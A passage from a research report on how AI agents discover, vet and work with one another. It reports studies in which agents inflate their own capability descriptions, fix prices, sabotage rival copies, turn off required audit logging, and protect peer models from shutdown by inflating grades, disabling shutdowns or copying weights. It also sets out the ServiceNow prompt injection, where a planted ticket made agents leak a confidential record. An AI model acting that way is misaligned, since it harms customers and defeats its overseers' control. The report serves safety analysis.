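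Both models are old and the experiment covers a single kind of task, so the percentages may not carry over to current models. But the direction of the effect fits earlier work on tools. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that assertive wording, a claim of active maintenance or an added usage example could shift a model's choice considerably. An attacker can also influence which candidates the model sees. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) cites an attack called ToolHijacker, in which a document planted in a tool library steers both the search and the selection towards the attacker's tool.

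Descriptions can become unreliable even when publishers aren't attackers. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built two small markets of ten real data-collection tools each, one for Amazon and one for Instagram. A model chooses these tools much as it would choose agents, by reading short descriptions. The researchers ran every tool on every product or account beforehand, so they knew which tools could answer each of the 360 questions per market. In the Amazon market, the best tool answered 92% of the questions, and four tools answered none.

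Each tool then got a seller, an AI agent that could rewrite the tool's description after each round. The seller saw a real output from its own tool, the current descriptions of all the tools, and how often buyers had chosen each one. Its only instruction was to get its tool selected more often. The prompt neither encouraged exaggeration nor required honesty. The buyers were two current coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which saw only the descriptions.

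Sellers running on all five models tested began to claim more, including data that their tools failed to return for more than half of the products or accounts. With four of the models, the exaggeration stayed mild and buyers kept choosing capable tools. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers listed data that was missing from their own sample output and copied the wording of popular competitors. The descriptions became so alike that buyers chose by list order instead. Their success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, where choosing at random would have given 28%, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

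*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such a decline. Suppose a careful customs agent costs €8 per declaration to run and does work worth €10 to the company, while a careless one costs €2 and does work worth €4. If half the agents are careful and the company can't tell which, it will pay at most the average value, €7. Careful agents lose money at that price and leave. Only careless ones remain, and the price falls to €4. The economist George Akerlof described this process for used cars in 1970, and Mittal argues that it leads to the only stable outcome wherever callers take descriptions at face value.

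*Toolflation* supports the argument only in part. In four of the five cases, descriptions became less accurate but buyers were no worse off. However, the experiment fixed prices and kept every tool in the market, so good sellers could not leave, which is the step that drives the decline Akerlof described. It also withheld vendors' names and usage counts from buyers and started a new session for each question, so buyers could not learn from experience. A real company would have at least some of that information.

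### Catching manipulated cards

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built a checker, SECCARD, that examines a card before the calling agent acts on it. It first confirms that the card has all the required fields. Fixed rules then look for hidden characters, suspicious addresses, sales language and excessive length. Finally, a language model, the judge, reads the card and classifies it as benign, suspicious or malicious. The judge has no tools or memory, so a card that manipulates it can corrupt the verdict but cannot make it take any other action.

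The researchers tested nine models as judges on 260 artificial cards, all manipulated. They measured each judge's recall, which is the share of manipulated cards it caught. Recall was 92.3% for GPT-5.5, 81.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, and 25.8% for Mistral Nemo, the weakest judge. Every judge had the same instructions, so the differences in recall come from the models.

Exaggerated claims were much harder to recognise than planted instructions, which is understandable because honest companies exaggerate too. Claude Opus 4.8 detected 97% of the cards with planted instructions but only 57% of those with claims exaggerated to win the ranking. Phi-4, a small open model, detected 17% of the exaggerated cards.

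In a second test, the researchers made ten manipulated versions of each of 60 real, benign cards. GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. However, an AI model had generated the altered cards to fit the researchers' own list of attacks, and neither test included an attacker who studied the judge and adapted. An attacker could run the same judge privately and revise a card until it passed. Even without a copy of the judge, an attacker could publish several versions of a card. If each of ten versions had an independent 10.7% chance of getting through, which is GPT-5.5's miss rate on real cards, at least one would get through 68% of the time.

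### When bad cards are rare

In the third test, the judges read 310 real cards from a survey of public websites. Two people had labeled 28 of them untrusted, though they considered only one malicious and the rest suspicious. GPT-5.5 flagged 89.3% of the untrusted cards and 5.0% of the benign ones.

In numbers of cards, it caught 25 of the 28 and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 282. So 25 of its 39 alarms were right, or 64%. That proportion depends heavily on how common bad cards are. If a fraction b of all cards is bad, and a judge catches a share r of those while wrongly flagging a share f of the others, the share of its alarms that are right is

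br / (br + (1 − b)f).

If only one card in 1,000 is untrusted, a set of 100,000 cards contains 100 untrusted ones, and the judge catches 89 of them. It also flags about 5,000 of the 99,900 trusted cards. Fewer than 2% of the cards it flags are actually untrusted, even though its error rates are the same as before.

| Judge | Untrusted cards caught (of 28) | Benign cards flagged (of 282) | Alarms that are right, in this sample | With 1 bad card in 100 | With 1 bad card in 1,000 |
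|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 | 64% | 15% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 | 92% | 54% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 73 | 27% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |

The last two columns assume that each judge's error rates stay the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite misses more bad cards than GPT-5.5 but does far better when bad cards are rare, because it seldom raises a false alarm. That false alarm rate is based on only two cards out of 282, so one or two more would change the result a good deal. The model also caught only 70.8% of the artificial attacks.

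How much false alarms matter depends on what the company does with flagged cards. If a person has to read every one, they will soon lose patience with 5,000 false alarms for 89 real ones. If A skips flagged cards, the company loses little, because 95% of the honest customs agents are still available, but the honest publishers that A skips lose the chance to be chosen. The company can also lose out when it needs a rare specialist, because A may skip the only agent that could have done the job.

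If A had skipped the cards GPT-5.5 flagged in the sample of 310, 271 would have remained, three of them untrusted. That lowers the share of untrusted cards from 9% to about 1%. But A doesn't choose at random. Manipulated cards are written to be chosen, and Qiao and colleagues' experiment suggests that a few words can strongly influence the choice. The share of untrusted agents among those A calls could therefore be well above 1%.

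### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that a card has not changed since the key holder signed it, but not that the card is true. The publisher's software computes the signature from the card's text and a secret key, without testing the claims in the text. A card with the claim "Classifies industrial valves with 99% accuracy" gets a valid signature even if the true figure is 40%. The signature also doesn't show which software will answer A's call, a separate problem covered in a later section on service meshes.

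Signatures are still worth having because they stop impersonation. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) cites analyses in which forged information succeeded up to 70% of the time when agents looked for one another without a central directory. According to the paper, signing substantially reduces this risk in ACP, another agent protocol that, like A2A, leaves signing optional. Signatures can also help against an attacker who has broken into an honest provider's website, if the provider keeps its key elsewhere and A refuses unsigned cards. They also make blame easier to assign, since a publisher cannot plausibly deny making a false claim that it signed.

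### Trial runs, and how an agent can pass them

Mittal proposes three remedies from economics: claims backed by evidence, tests, and reputation. The paper reports no experiments, but it usefully notes that an agent stops benefiting from exaggeration when the burden of keeping it up outweighs the gain. Each remedy is meant to increase that burden, so each fails where a dishonest agent finds an easy way around it.

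A trial run can screen out incompetent agents while taking competent ones little effort. The purchasing company could test each agent on five old declarations whose tariff codes the customs authority has confirmed, and reject any agent that gets one wrong. An agent that is right half the time would pass only 3% of these trials, but one that is right 85% of the time would pass only 44%. If the company allows one mistake, the pass rates rise to 19% and 84%. Longer trials distinguish the two agents better but take more time and money.

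Open discovery weakens the test because A can try many agents. If A gives the strict trial to 100 agents that are right only half the time, about three will pass with perfect scores by luck.

Operators can also game trials by recognising standard questions, or by answering a new customer's first few requests with an expensive model and later ones with a cheap one. Mittal points out that a provider can change the model behind an agent without changing its card, so a good result last week is weak evidence of how the agent performs today. The company can respond by mixing questions with known answers into ordinary work for as long as it uses the agent. This works for tariff codes, where old cases supply the answers, but much less well for a legal opinion or a market forecast.

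To test X, A also has to invoke it and read its reply, which may contain planted instructions. A company that lets A search for agents but requires approval for every call must therefore approve the trials too or run them in a separate system with no access to anything valuable. The test material also needs some care, because old declarations reveal what the company imports.

### Reputation

Reputation lets a company learn from other people's experience. A customs agent with 5,000 accepted declarations is a better choice than one with only a well-written card. An agent that expects years of work also has a reason not to cheat on a single job.

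This works only if an agent can't easily escape a bad reputation. Suppose an agent can gain €500 by misusing one client's documents, and a new domain, card and identity cost €10. It can cheat and come back under another name, and its old record won't affect it. Mittal assumes that identities last long enough to build up a history, and proposes that agents put down a deposit, which they forfeit if they mislead a client. In this example the deposit would have to exceed €490, and be larger still if the cheating might go unnoticed. A deposit that high would also keep out small honest newcomers.

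An operator can fake a history by having its own agents hire and praise one another, or earn a real one on small jobs and then cheat on a large one. It may also be able to take over the account of an agent with a good reputation, as has happened with ordinary software packages. Even without fraud, popular agents can become more popular because they were chosen before. A customs agent that gets the first hundred jobs by luck will have the longest record when A chooses an agent for the next one. Pautsch and colleagues warn that agents that recommend one another may entrench mediocre or unsafe choices.

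Records are also only as reliable as the feedback behind them. A client can see at once that an agent has crashed, but not that a confident answer is wrong. If the customs authority takes six months to find a wrong tariff code, the agent may collect good ratings until then. Errors also compound when agents subcontract. In Mittal's example, three agents in a row, each right 85% of the time, produce a correct result only 61% of the time, and the client may not know which agent made the mistake.

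### Reviewed registries

A reviewer can combine the checks described so far by reading the card with a checker's help, verifying the signature, running a long trial and asking previous clients. The company pays for this once instead of at every search. Independent testers could spread the cost across many companies by publishing signed results that they all rely on. Mittal wants these testers to act like notaries and record exactly which test they ran, so that others can repeat it. A tester that simply vouches for an agent may have taken money from its owner. Even with such records, collusion can be profitable for a while, and a tester can choose questions that make a client look good without falsifying anything.

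*Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* argues that admission deserves particular attention because later monitoring can't fully repair a bad decision. An agent admitted dishonestly then takes part in searches and affects other agents' reputations. The argument has some merit, but admission only assesses an agent on a particular day. The operator can change the model afterwards, an attacker can take over the provider, and a newcomer can register a name that differs from a reviewed agent's by one letter. Approvals should therefore expire, and any version change should trigger a new test. Pautsch and colleagues' prototype registry permanently stores each version of an agent's description and can mark it as withdrawn. This reveals changes to the description, but not a change of model when the description stays the same.

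Checking agents is far more practical when there are few of them. If a reviewer considers 30 agents for the registry, a judge with a 5.0% false-alarm rate will wrongly flag one or two, and the reviewer can quickly read their cards. The same judge would produce about 5,000 false alarms in a directory of 100,000 agents.

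## Experiments on how agents treat the agents they work with

A reviewer can confirm that X classifies valves correctly and still not know how X and A will behave when they work together. Each will read the other's messages and may rely on them, ignore them or work against their sender. Researchers ran many experiments on this behaviour in 2026. In nearly all of them, the experimenters chose which agents worked together, so most of the failures below could happen just as easily in a fixed call graph.

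### Sharing a job

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) has the widest set of experiments, on groups of 3 to 80 Claude agents.

Groups did well when no member depended on another's work. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own machine, and they shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. The group, running on the model Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately on assigned parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the assigned parts, and within those parts the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Much of the group's advantage therefore came from the agents' freedom to choose where to look.

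Agents did worse when they had to build one product together. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to write an online fantasy game and measured the share of their proposed code changes that entered the shared version. That share fell as groups grew, steeply for two older models. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents 980, but few were accepted, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. Assigning roles or appointing one agent chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

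Copies of a model also tend to do the same thing at the same moment. In an early version of the game test, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, agents had to share a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with about 30 automatic requests a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises the related worry that copies of a model may start misbehaving together. Recruiting agents that run on other models might make a team less uniform. Anthropic expects more variety among agents with different models and histories, but the agents in its groups were all Claude.

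### Collusion and sabotage

Agents can also cooperate at their customers' expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents with identical costs sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched one another's prices to the penny without the channel, by reading a public listings board. Anthropic does not report how often this happened. A company that asks three approved customs agents for quotes runs the same risk. Open discovery might reduce this risk, because a newcomer could undercut the others, but the experiment had no newcomers.

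The most hostile behaviour occurred in a test in which three copies of a model each had to convert the same program to a different language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model, for four hours each time. With every model, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other, for instance by disabling accounts or repeatedly killing processes. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, in some cases after one agent had won by force and then reversed what it had done. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

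A truce between agents may not be what their users wanted. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest between the three languages, and the agents whose languages lost abandoned their users' instructions. The agent that favoured Rust had looked for measures that would seem neutral but let Rust win.

The fight could happen only because the agents had incompatible orders and each had enough access to lock out the others. Outside agents work for other owners, so conflicting orders should be more common among recruits than among the company's own five agents. But X has no administrator rights on the company's machines unless someone passes them on.

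### Trusting the wrong colleague

An agent that invokes a specialist agent for knowledge it lacks has to decide how far to believe the specialist. Anthropic's tests suggest that models can trust other agents too much or too little.

In one test, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The agent could have caught the liar by comparing the reports, which overlapped, but nobody warned it that a scout might be unreliable. When this rate was set higher, Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

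The opposite error appeared when groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were each known to only one agent. Across 400 runs per model, Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. A company's own agents could therefore outvote a customs specialist that the company had paid for. Anthropic notes that making agents generally more trusting would fix one of these errors and worsen the other.

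### How misbehaviour spreads

A well-behaved agent may also pick up bad behaviour from other agents. Qiao and colleagues put three agents running on Llama 3 8B, a small and now old model, into a group chat. They gave the agents rules, such as never to use numbers, then sent messages designed to make them break those rules. These attacks succeeded between 0% and 40% of the time, with only three to five runs per test. Qiao and colleagues report that "once one agent broke protocol, others often followed". But the agents all ran on the same model and read the attacker's message, so a message that worked on one was likely to work on the others anyway. In a separate test, one agent revealed a secret and the other two did not repeat it.

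Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, tested more carefully whether misalignment spreads between agents. Three agents played five rounds of a game in which they talked before each decision to cooperate or betray the others. Before and after the game, one agent with ordinary instructions answered yes-or-no questions about its character. Its two opponents either had the same instructions, or one was benevolent and the other was told to win by any means, including lying. The effect depended heavily on the model across more than 3,500 games, some of which tested remedies. The table shows the change in one trait, Machiavellianism, in percentage points.

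| Model | After playing two ordinary opponents | After playing one malicious and one benevolent opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +6 | +36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +25 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −9 | −8 |

One bad opponent clearly affected Llama and DeepSeek but hardly affected the other two models. However, the questionnaire measures self-reports, and an agent that gives more ruthless answers may not act more ruthlessly.

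Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, studied agents' actions. Agents exchanged unscripted test and maintenance reports before setting up software, under a rule that audit logging must stay on. In 503 of 2,400 decisions, an agent turned logging off. The rate was 40% when the agents had an incentive to do so, 13% under neutral conditions and 10% under pressure. In a second task, which required an independent identity check before agents approved a request, none of 1,800 decisions broke the rule.

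To find out what led to a violation, Chidichimo removed messages from the record and tested the deciding agent again. In 74% of the 485 violations that qualified for analysis, a message from another agent directly supported the violation. In 61%, there were several messages that each gave enough support on its own. Removing only the most important message in those cases left the violation rate at 93%. A company that traces a bad decision to one recruited agent may therefore find that dropping that agent changes nothing, because others had said much the same.

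Teams can also reach less ethical solutions than a single agent does, even without a bad member or a planted message. Anthropic found this in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team, where the groups' solutions were also more effective.

### Where the bad member sits

The damage one agent can do depends on its position in the team. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six common frameworks they tried for building teams, every agent did, even in some teams with a reviewer.

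*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of five agents, running on small models, that predicted a person's income, risk of reoffending or return to hospital. The researchers replaced some agents' answers with sexist ones and measured how many later decisions changed. They also compared the centre of a star-shaped team, where one agent coordinates the rest, with its edge.

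| Test | Interference at the centre | Interference at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, CrewAI: agents relying on the falsehood | 100% | 15.9% |
| Xie and colleagues, LangGraph: agents relying on the falsehood | 100% | 9.7% |
| Chataigner and colleagues, Qwen3-8B: other agents' decisions that changed | about 27% | almost none with one to three edge agents, about 13.5% with all four |

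The purchasing company's agents are arranged similarly, with A near the centre. If X only answers A's questions, it sits at the edge. X would be far more dangerous if it divided the work or combined the results. The company can decide in advance which position any recruit may take, even if it doesn't know which agent A will recruit.

Xie and colleagues also give a formula for the spread. Let sᵢ(t) be the chance that agent i relies on the falsehood in round t, β the chance that a message from an agent that relies on it convinces its reader, and δ the chance that an agent drops the falsehood again. Then

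sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))],

where the product runs over every agent j whose messages i reads. The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them convinces agent i. A rare falsehood grows at first if βρ > δ. Here ρ is the spectral radius of the network, a number that rises as agents have more links through which to pass messages on.

If messages and replies travel along the company's four arrows, ρ is 1.85. Adding X as a contact of A raises it to 2.07, while permitting all 20 calls among the original five agents raises it to 4. By this measure, adding one agent at the edge creates much less risk than letting all the existing agents call each other. But the fitted values of β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92 and those of δ never exceeded 0.025, so a falsehood would spread even in the company's present graph. The formula also assumes that all links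 are equally strong, but the results from the edge of the star suggest that coordinators often disregard what a single worker reports.

The two studies seem to disagree about densely connected teams. Xie and colleagues found that when all the agents talked to one another, the falsehood reached nearly everyone within three steps. Chataigner and colleagues found such teams the hardest to sway. With Qwen3-8B, replacing four of the five answers changed only 12% of later decisions. In a chain, replacing the first agent's answer changed about 25% of the next agent's decisions.

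The results probably differ because of what the agents knew. Every agent in *Corrupting Ties* could see the full case, and in the dense teams each had usually reached its own view before hearing the others. In *From Spark to Fire*, the agents had little reason to doubt a notice about a data source. More connections expose an agent to more independent judgements in the first study, but to more repetitions of the same claim in the second. A company would therefore do better to have A estimate a tariff code itself before it reads X's estimate.

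The wording of a false claim also mattered. In a chain built with LangChain, a bare false claim spoiled at most 3.3% of results, but it spoiled 85% to 97% when Xie and colleagues presented it as company policy or as something an administrator had verified. Reading the transcripts may not reveal such influence. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) describes chains in which one agent read planted public comments and passed its opinion on. The opinion shifted, but the agents almost never repeated the comments' claims. The size of the shift varied fourfold depending on which model read the comments, and the arrangement of the chain made no difference.

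### Loyalty between models

Agents may also protect one another from the people in charge. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models office tasks at a fictional company, such as grading another agent's work or clearing files from a server. Doing the task faithfully would have led to the other agent's shutdown or deletion. No instruction mentioned protecting the other agent. The model learned from a company file, its prompt or a stored memory that it had cooperated with that agent before.

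All eight models protected the other agent in some runs, for example by inflating its grades. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted agent in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied another agent's model files to a different server in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused the task openly and called the shutdown unethical. The models did more for agents they had worked well with, but they also protected some that had been uncooperative.

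An artificial scenario can prompt the behaviour it is meant to detect. Kahn cites Google DeepMind research on a related finding, that models resist their own shutdown. The resistance almost disappeared when the researchers removed wording that stressed how important the model's goal was, and companies rarely use such wording. Dawn Song, who led the work on protecting peers, replied that her team's prompts contained no such wording. That answers the objection, but the scenarios had other strong cues. The record of past cooperation included a trust score, which was 9.5 out of 10 for a good peer, and few real companies would show an agent such a number just before asking it to decide what happens to that peer. Potter and colleagues themselves list role-playing as a possible explanation.

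A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within ten percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than twenty. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same settings, so the 99.7% reported for that model is not stable.

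The replication also replaced the threatened agent with a human employee who would lose their job. The four models tested protected the human about as much as they had protected the agent. This suggests a broad reluctance to harm a colleague and makes a special loyalty among machines unlikely. Outside the laboratory, i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports that the research organisation METR has documented agents benefiting their group by giving up their own chance of completing a task.

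The risk for the purchasing company is that A will give a biased reference for an agent it has worked with. If A has worked well with X for a year, A should not decide whether X stays in the registry. Testing X on old declarations would be safer. A fixed call graph doesn't remove this risk and may increase it, because A works with the same few agents every day, whereas it has no history with an agent it has just discovered.

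### What choosing partners would add

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) identifies six main ways teams fail even when one organisation controls every agent. Using a fixed call graph therefore does not prevent the failures in these experiments. Letting agents choose their partners freely changes which agents join the team, but the experiments do not include that choice.

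An attacker can therefore supply more than one member. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) studied managers that give the same subtask to several agents and combine their answers. Malicious agents that rehearsed their answers on a copy of the system succeeded in up to 100% of attacks against the usual ways of combining answers. A safer rule, which selects the answer most similar to a large enough group of the others, withstood every attack in the tests, but it relies on most of the agents being honest.

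A person can check that three customs agents on a reviewed list have different owners, but in an open directory one attacker can publish many agents. If the attacker owns 10% of the entries and agent A picks three at random, the attacker controls at least two of the three 2.8% of the time. If the attacker owns 30%, that rises to 21.6%, and manipulated descriptions would raise it further.

A free choice of partners also lets A replace a colleague that disagrees with it. In Anthropic's group decisions, the member with the decisive fact could not be dismissed. An agent that can dismiss members might drop the only one that is right and hire one that agrees with the majority. The same freedom would have helped the agent with the lying scout. Whether agents would use this freedom to dismiss liars or dissenters is an open question that bears directly on the case for open discovery. Even a justified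 dismissal may come too late, since *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) warns that false information in a team's shared memory makes a compromise much harder to undo.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents organised themselves in a way nobody had planned, using an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face.

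No published experiment seems to measure whether agents recruit more helpers than a task needs. The closest evidence comes from Cohere's coding teams, in which one model delegated readily without any gain. That result concerns only subagents, and it could reflect poor judgement about when help is useful. To distinguish poor judgement from power-seeking, researchers could set tasks that one agent can finish alone, vary the price of recruits, and see whether the agent keeps any of them working after the task is done. If the agent recruits too many only when they are free, it mainly needs a budget. Spending its budget on helpers it has no use for would be much stronger evidence of power-seeking.

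## What deployed systems show

Deployed systems could show some things that the experiments do not, such as how often companies give work to agents they have not reviewed and how often that goes wrong. There is little to observe yet, because very few agents are open to strangers on the public Internet.

### Agents with a public card

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues counted public agents while building their card checker. They requested an Agent Card from each of 36.1 million domains in a March 2026 web crawl and found 310 different cards with all eight required fields, about one for every 116,000 domains. They also cite a 2026 survey in which 57% of professionals reported having agents in production. Most of those agents presumably work inside one company or behind a login and have no reason to publish a card.

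Two people labelled the 310 cards separately, agreed on 300 and settled the other ten by discussion. They ended with 282 benign cards, 27 suspicious ones and one malicious one. Both had labelled the same card malicious, and all ten disagreements were about whether a card was benign or suspicious.

The labels describe only the text of the cards, so an agent whose card is rated benign may misuse the documents it receives, and one whose card is rated suspicious may do honest work. For example, the publisher of a card at emc2ai.io claims 94.7% accuracy for an agent called Einstein and writes that when someone wants a crypto agent or a blockchain analysis tool, "Einstein should be the top recommendation". The checker's fixed rules rated this card suspicious and its language-model judges rated it malicious, but a person might take it for ordinary advertising.

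One malicious card is also too few to give a useful rate. If the 310 were a random sample of a much larger population, the true share of malicious cards could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.8%. A count of cards also does not measure traffic, since one of the 310 agents might receive a million calls a day and the rest none.

A much smaller search found more cards. In September 2026, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a page on the software directory APIs.io, listed 421 providers with a card, and 258 of them passed its checks.

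| | Domain probe | APIs.io |
|---|---|---|
| Where it looked | 36.1 million domains from a March 2026 crawl | Providers in its own catalogue |
| What it counted | Individual cards | Providers with a card |
| Total, including faulty cards | not reported | 421 |
| Total that passed its checks | 310 | 258 |

Faulty cards explain much of the gap between 310 and 421. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues discarded any card that lacked a required field. APIs.io kept 124 that failed a basic check and another 36 at an old address that current A2A software does not use. The companies in its catalogue sell services to other software, so they are more likely than most to publish a card. The catalogue may also include sites that the March crawl missed.

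The two projects also disagree about what makes a card valid. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues required a field named "supportedInterfaces", but APIs.io treats that name as an error and expects "additionalInterfaces". Both cite version 1.0 of A2A as the standard, yet ten of the 14 largest providers that APIs.io rates as conformant are marked as using version 0.3. A card could therefore pass one test and fail the other, so neither project's figure confirms the other's. In the purchasing company's case, A might overlook a suitable customs agent only because its publisher used a different version of the format.

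Either way, the supply is a few hundred agents, and skills are unevenly spread among their providers. The 14 largest conformant providers account for 708 of the 2,667 skills in the APIs.io list. Some sell things that A could use. Sirenic, for instance, offers data from official company registers in France and other European countries, which would help A check a new supplier. But several others sell payment services, reputation checks or directories to agents, and those are useful mainly if agents are already buying from one another.

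### Marketplaces where agents hire agents

Some companies are building marketplaces where AI agents can discover and invoke one another. On 30 June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched OKX AI, where agents can hire one another and settle payments on their own (PYMNTS, *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business*, 2026). It opened to developers after a private trial with fifty service firms (Ramesh, *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*, 2026). Developers can connect agents built with common tools such as Claude Code, and they don't need an ordinary OKX account.

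*Криптобіржа OKX хоче, щоб агенти зі штучним інтелектом платили один одному* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, describes some of the first services. CertiK checks the security of a digital wallet or token before an agent completes a transaction. CoinAnk sells live market data and charges for each query. GenLayer provides a way to settle disputes between agents. OKX gives agents wallets and lasting identities, and intends them to build reputations they can take elsewhere.

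These first services come from named companies and do narrow, well-defined jobs. A business that wanted market data could review CoinAnk once and add it to a fixed list, without needing open discovery. The marketplace would matter more if it attracted thousands of small sellers that no buyer could review in advance. OKX is aiming for that, since it is trying to attract individual entrepreneurs as well as crypto developers.

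The fifty firms in the trial were sellers, and their number does not measure how much anyone bought. Haider Rafique, OKX's marketing chief, expects trade between agents to become a trillion-dollar market within five years, but OKX wants to run that market. Neither Ramesh nor Сизов reports how many jobs were completed, how much was paid, or how many disputes arose. Both wrote within a day of the launch, so their not mentioning fraud is no evidence that the marketplace is safe.

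Fetch.ai's Agentverse, another platform where developers can list agents for others to find, has the same problem. Publishing a listing takes little effort, and an abandoned agent can stay listed for years. The GPT Store and the two other marketplaces that supplied agents for *AgentSearchBench* together had thousands of listings, far more than the number of public Agent Cards, but many of those agents could not do the tasks their descriptions suggested.

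Payments would be better evidence than listings, but an operator can fake payments too. An operator with two agents could have them pay the same cent back and forth 10,000 times a day. That would produce 3.65 million paid jobs a year, and the operator would lose only the transaction fees. To show real use, a marketplace would have to count jobs between agents with unrelated owners, and preferably repeat buyers too.

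Even an accurate count of completed jobs can include bad work. Macaroon Network, a marketplace in the APIs.io list, advertises that it releases payment only if the result passes a test fixed in advance. That could work well for a stock check or a file conversion, but it would work badly for a tariff code, because an error can take months to discover. Albert Castellana, a co-founder of GenLayer, told reporters that finding services and resolving disagreements were the biggest obstacles to adoption. GenLayer sells dispute resolution, so he has a commercial interest in saying so, but the tariff example suggests that he has a point.

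### The ServiceNow case

Discovery inside a single company is easier to study because widely sold products already include it. ServiceNow sells software for running help desks and other internal services. Its AI product, Now Assist, includes agents that can find one another and share work even if nobody has put them in the same workflow. In November 2025, the security firm AppOmni showed how someone outside a conversation could exploit this.

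One agent could find another only if three conditions held, and all three held by default. The language model had to support discovery, and both available models did. The agents had to be on the same team, and the software automatically grouped agents that a customer deployed to the same chat assistant. Each agent also had to be marked as discoverable, which happened when someone published it. Whenever a task needed another agent, a background component searched the team for a suitable one. According to AppOmni, most users and even administrators did not know this component existed.

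Aaron Costello, who led the research, set up two of ServiceNow's standard agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One read and summarised help-desk tickets. The other could read, create and change records. He also created an ordinary user who could submit tickets but not read anyone else's.

As that user, Costello submitted a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent that read it. The agent was to look up the description of a different, confidential ticket and copy it into this one before continuing its work. If it could not do this itself, it was to look for other agents that could.

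The administrator then asked the first agent to deal with the new ticket. The agent read the planted text and invoked the record-keeping agent, which copied the confidential description into the new ticket. The ordinary user, who owned that ticket, could then read the description. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to send records out by email and to give a malicious user administrator rights.

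The attack worked because Now Assist agents normally act with the permissions of the person who started the conversation, here an administrator, rather than those of the person who wrote the text they are reading. The record-keeping agent was a confused deputy, much like Tymshare's compiler, because it used the administrator's permissions to open the confidential ticket for someone who had no right to open it.

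Discovery made the attack easier. The software would find whichever agent could do the job, so Costello's text did not have to name the record-keeping agent. An attacker could therefore send the same ticket to many companies without knowing which agents they used.

Automatic grouping also adds connections to the call graph without anyone approving them. A team of ten agents that are all allowed to call each other has 90 possible caller-recipient pairs. Publishing an eleventh agent adds 20 more, though the person publishing it may think of this as adding one agent. The new pairs include agents that read outsiders' text calling agents that can change records.

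The Hacker News reports that ServiceNow told AppOmni the system was working as intended, then updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. This response makes sense if a customer knowingly accepts team-wide discovery. Team-wide discovery is harder to defend as a default, because a customer who has never heard of the feature has not knowingly accepted it. By publishing two agents in the same place, that customer still permits them to discover, choose and invoke each other, and to pass on an administrator's authority.

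AppOmni recommends four changes:

- Run powerful tools, such as those that change records or send email, in supervised mode, so that a user reviews each action first.
- Keep a particular override setting switched off. If it is on, an agent with a single autonomous tool runs all its tools without supervision. ServiceNow leaves it off by default.
- Divide agents into small teams that each do one kind of task, so that an agent that reads tickets cannot find one that changes records.
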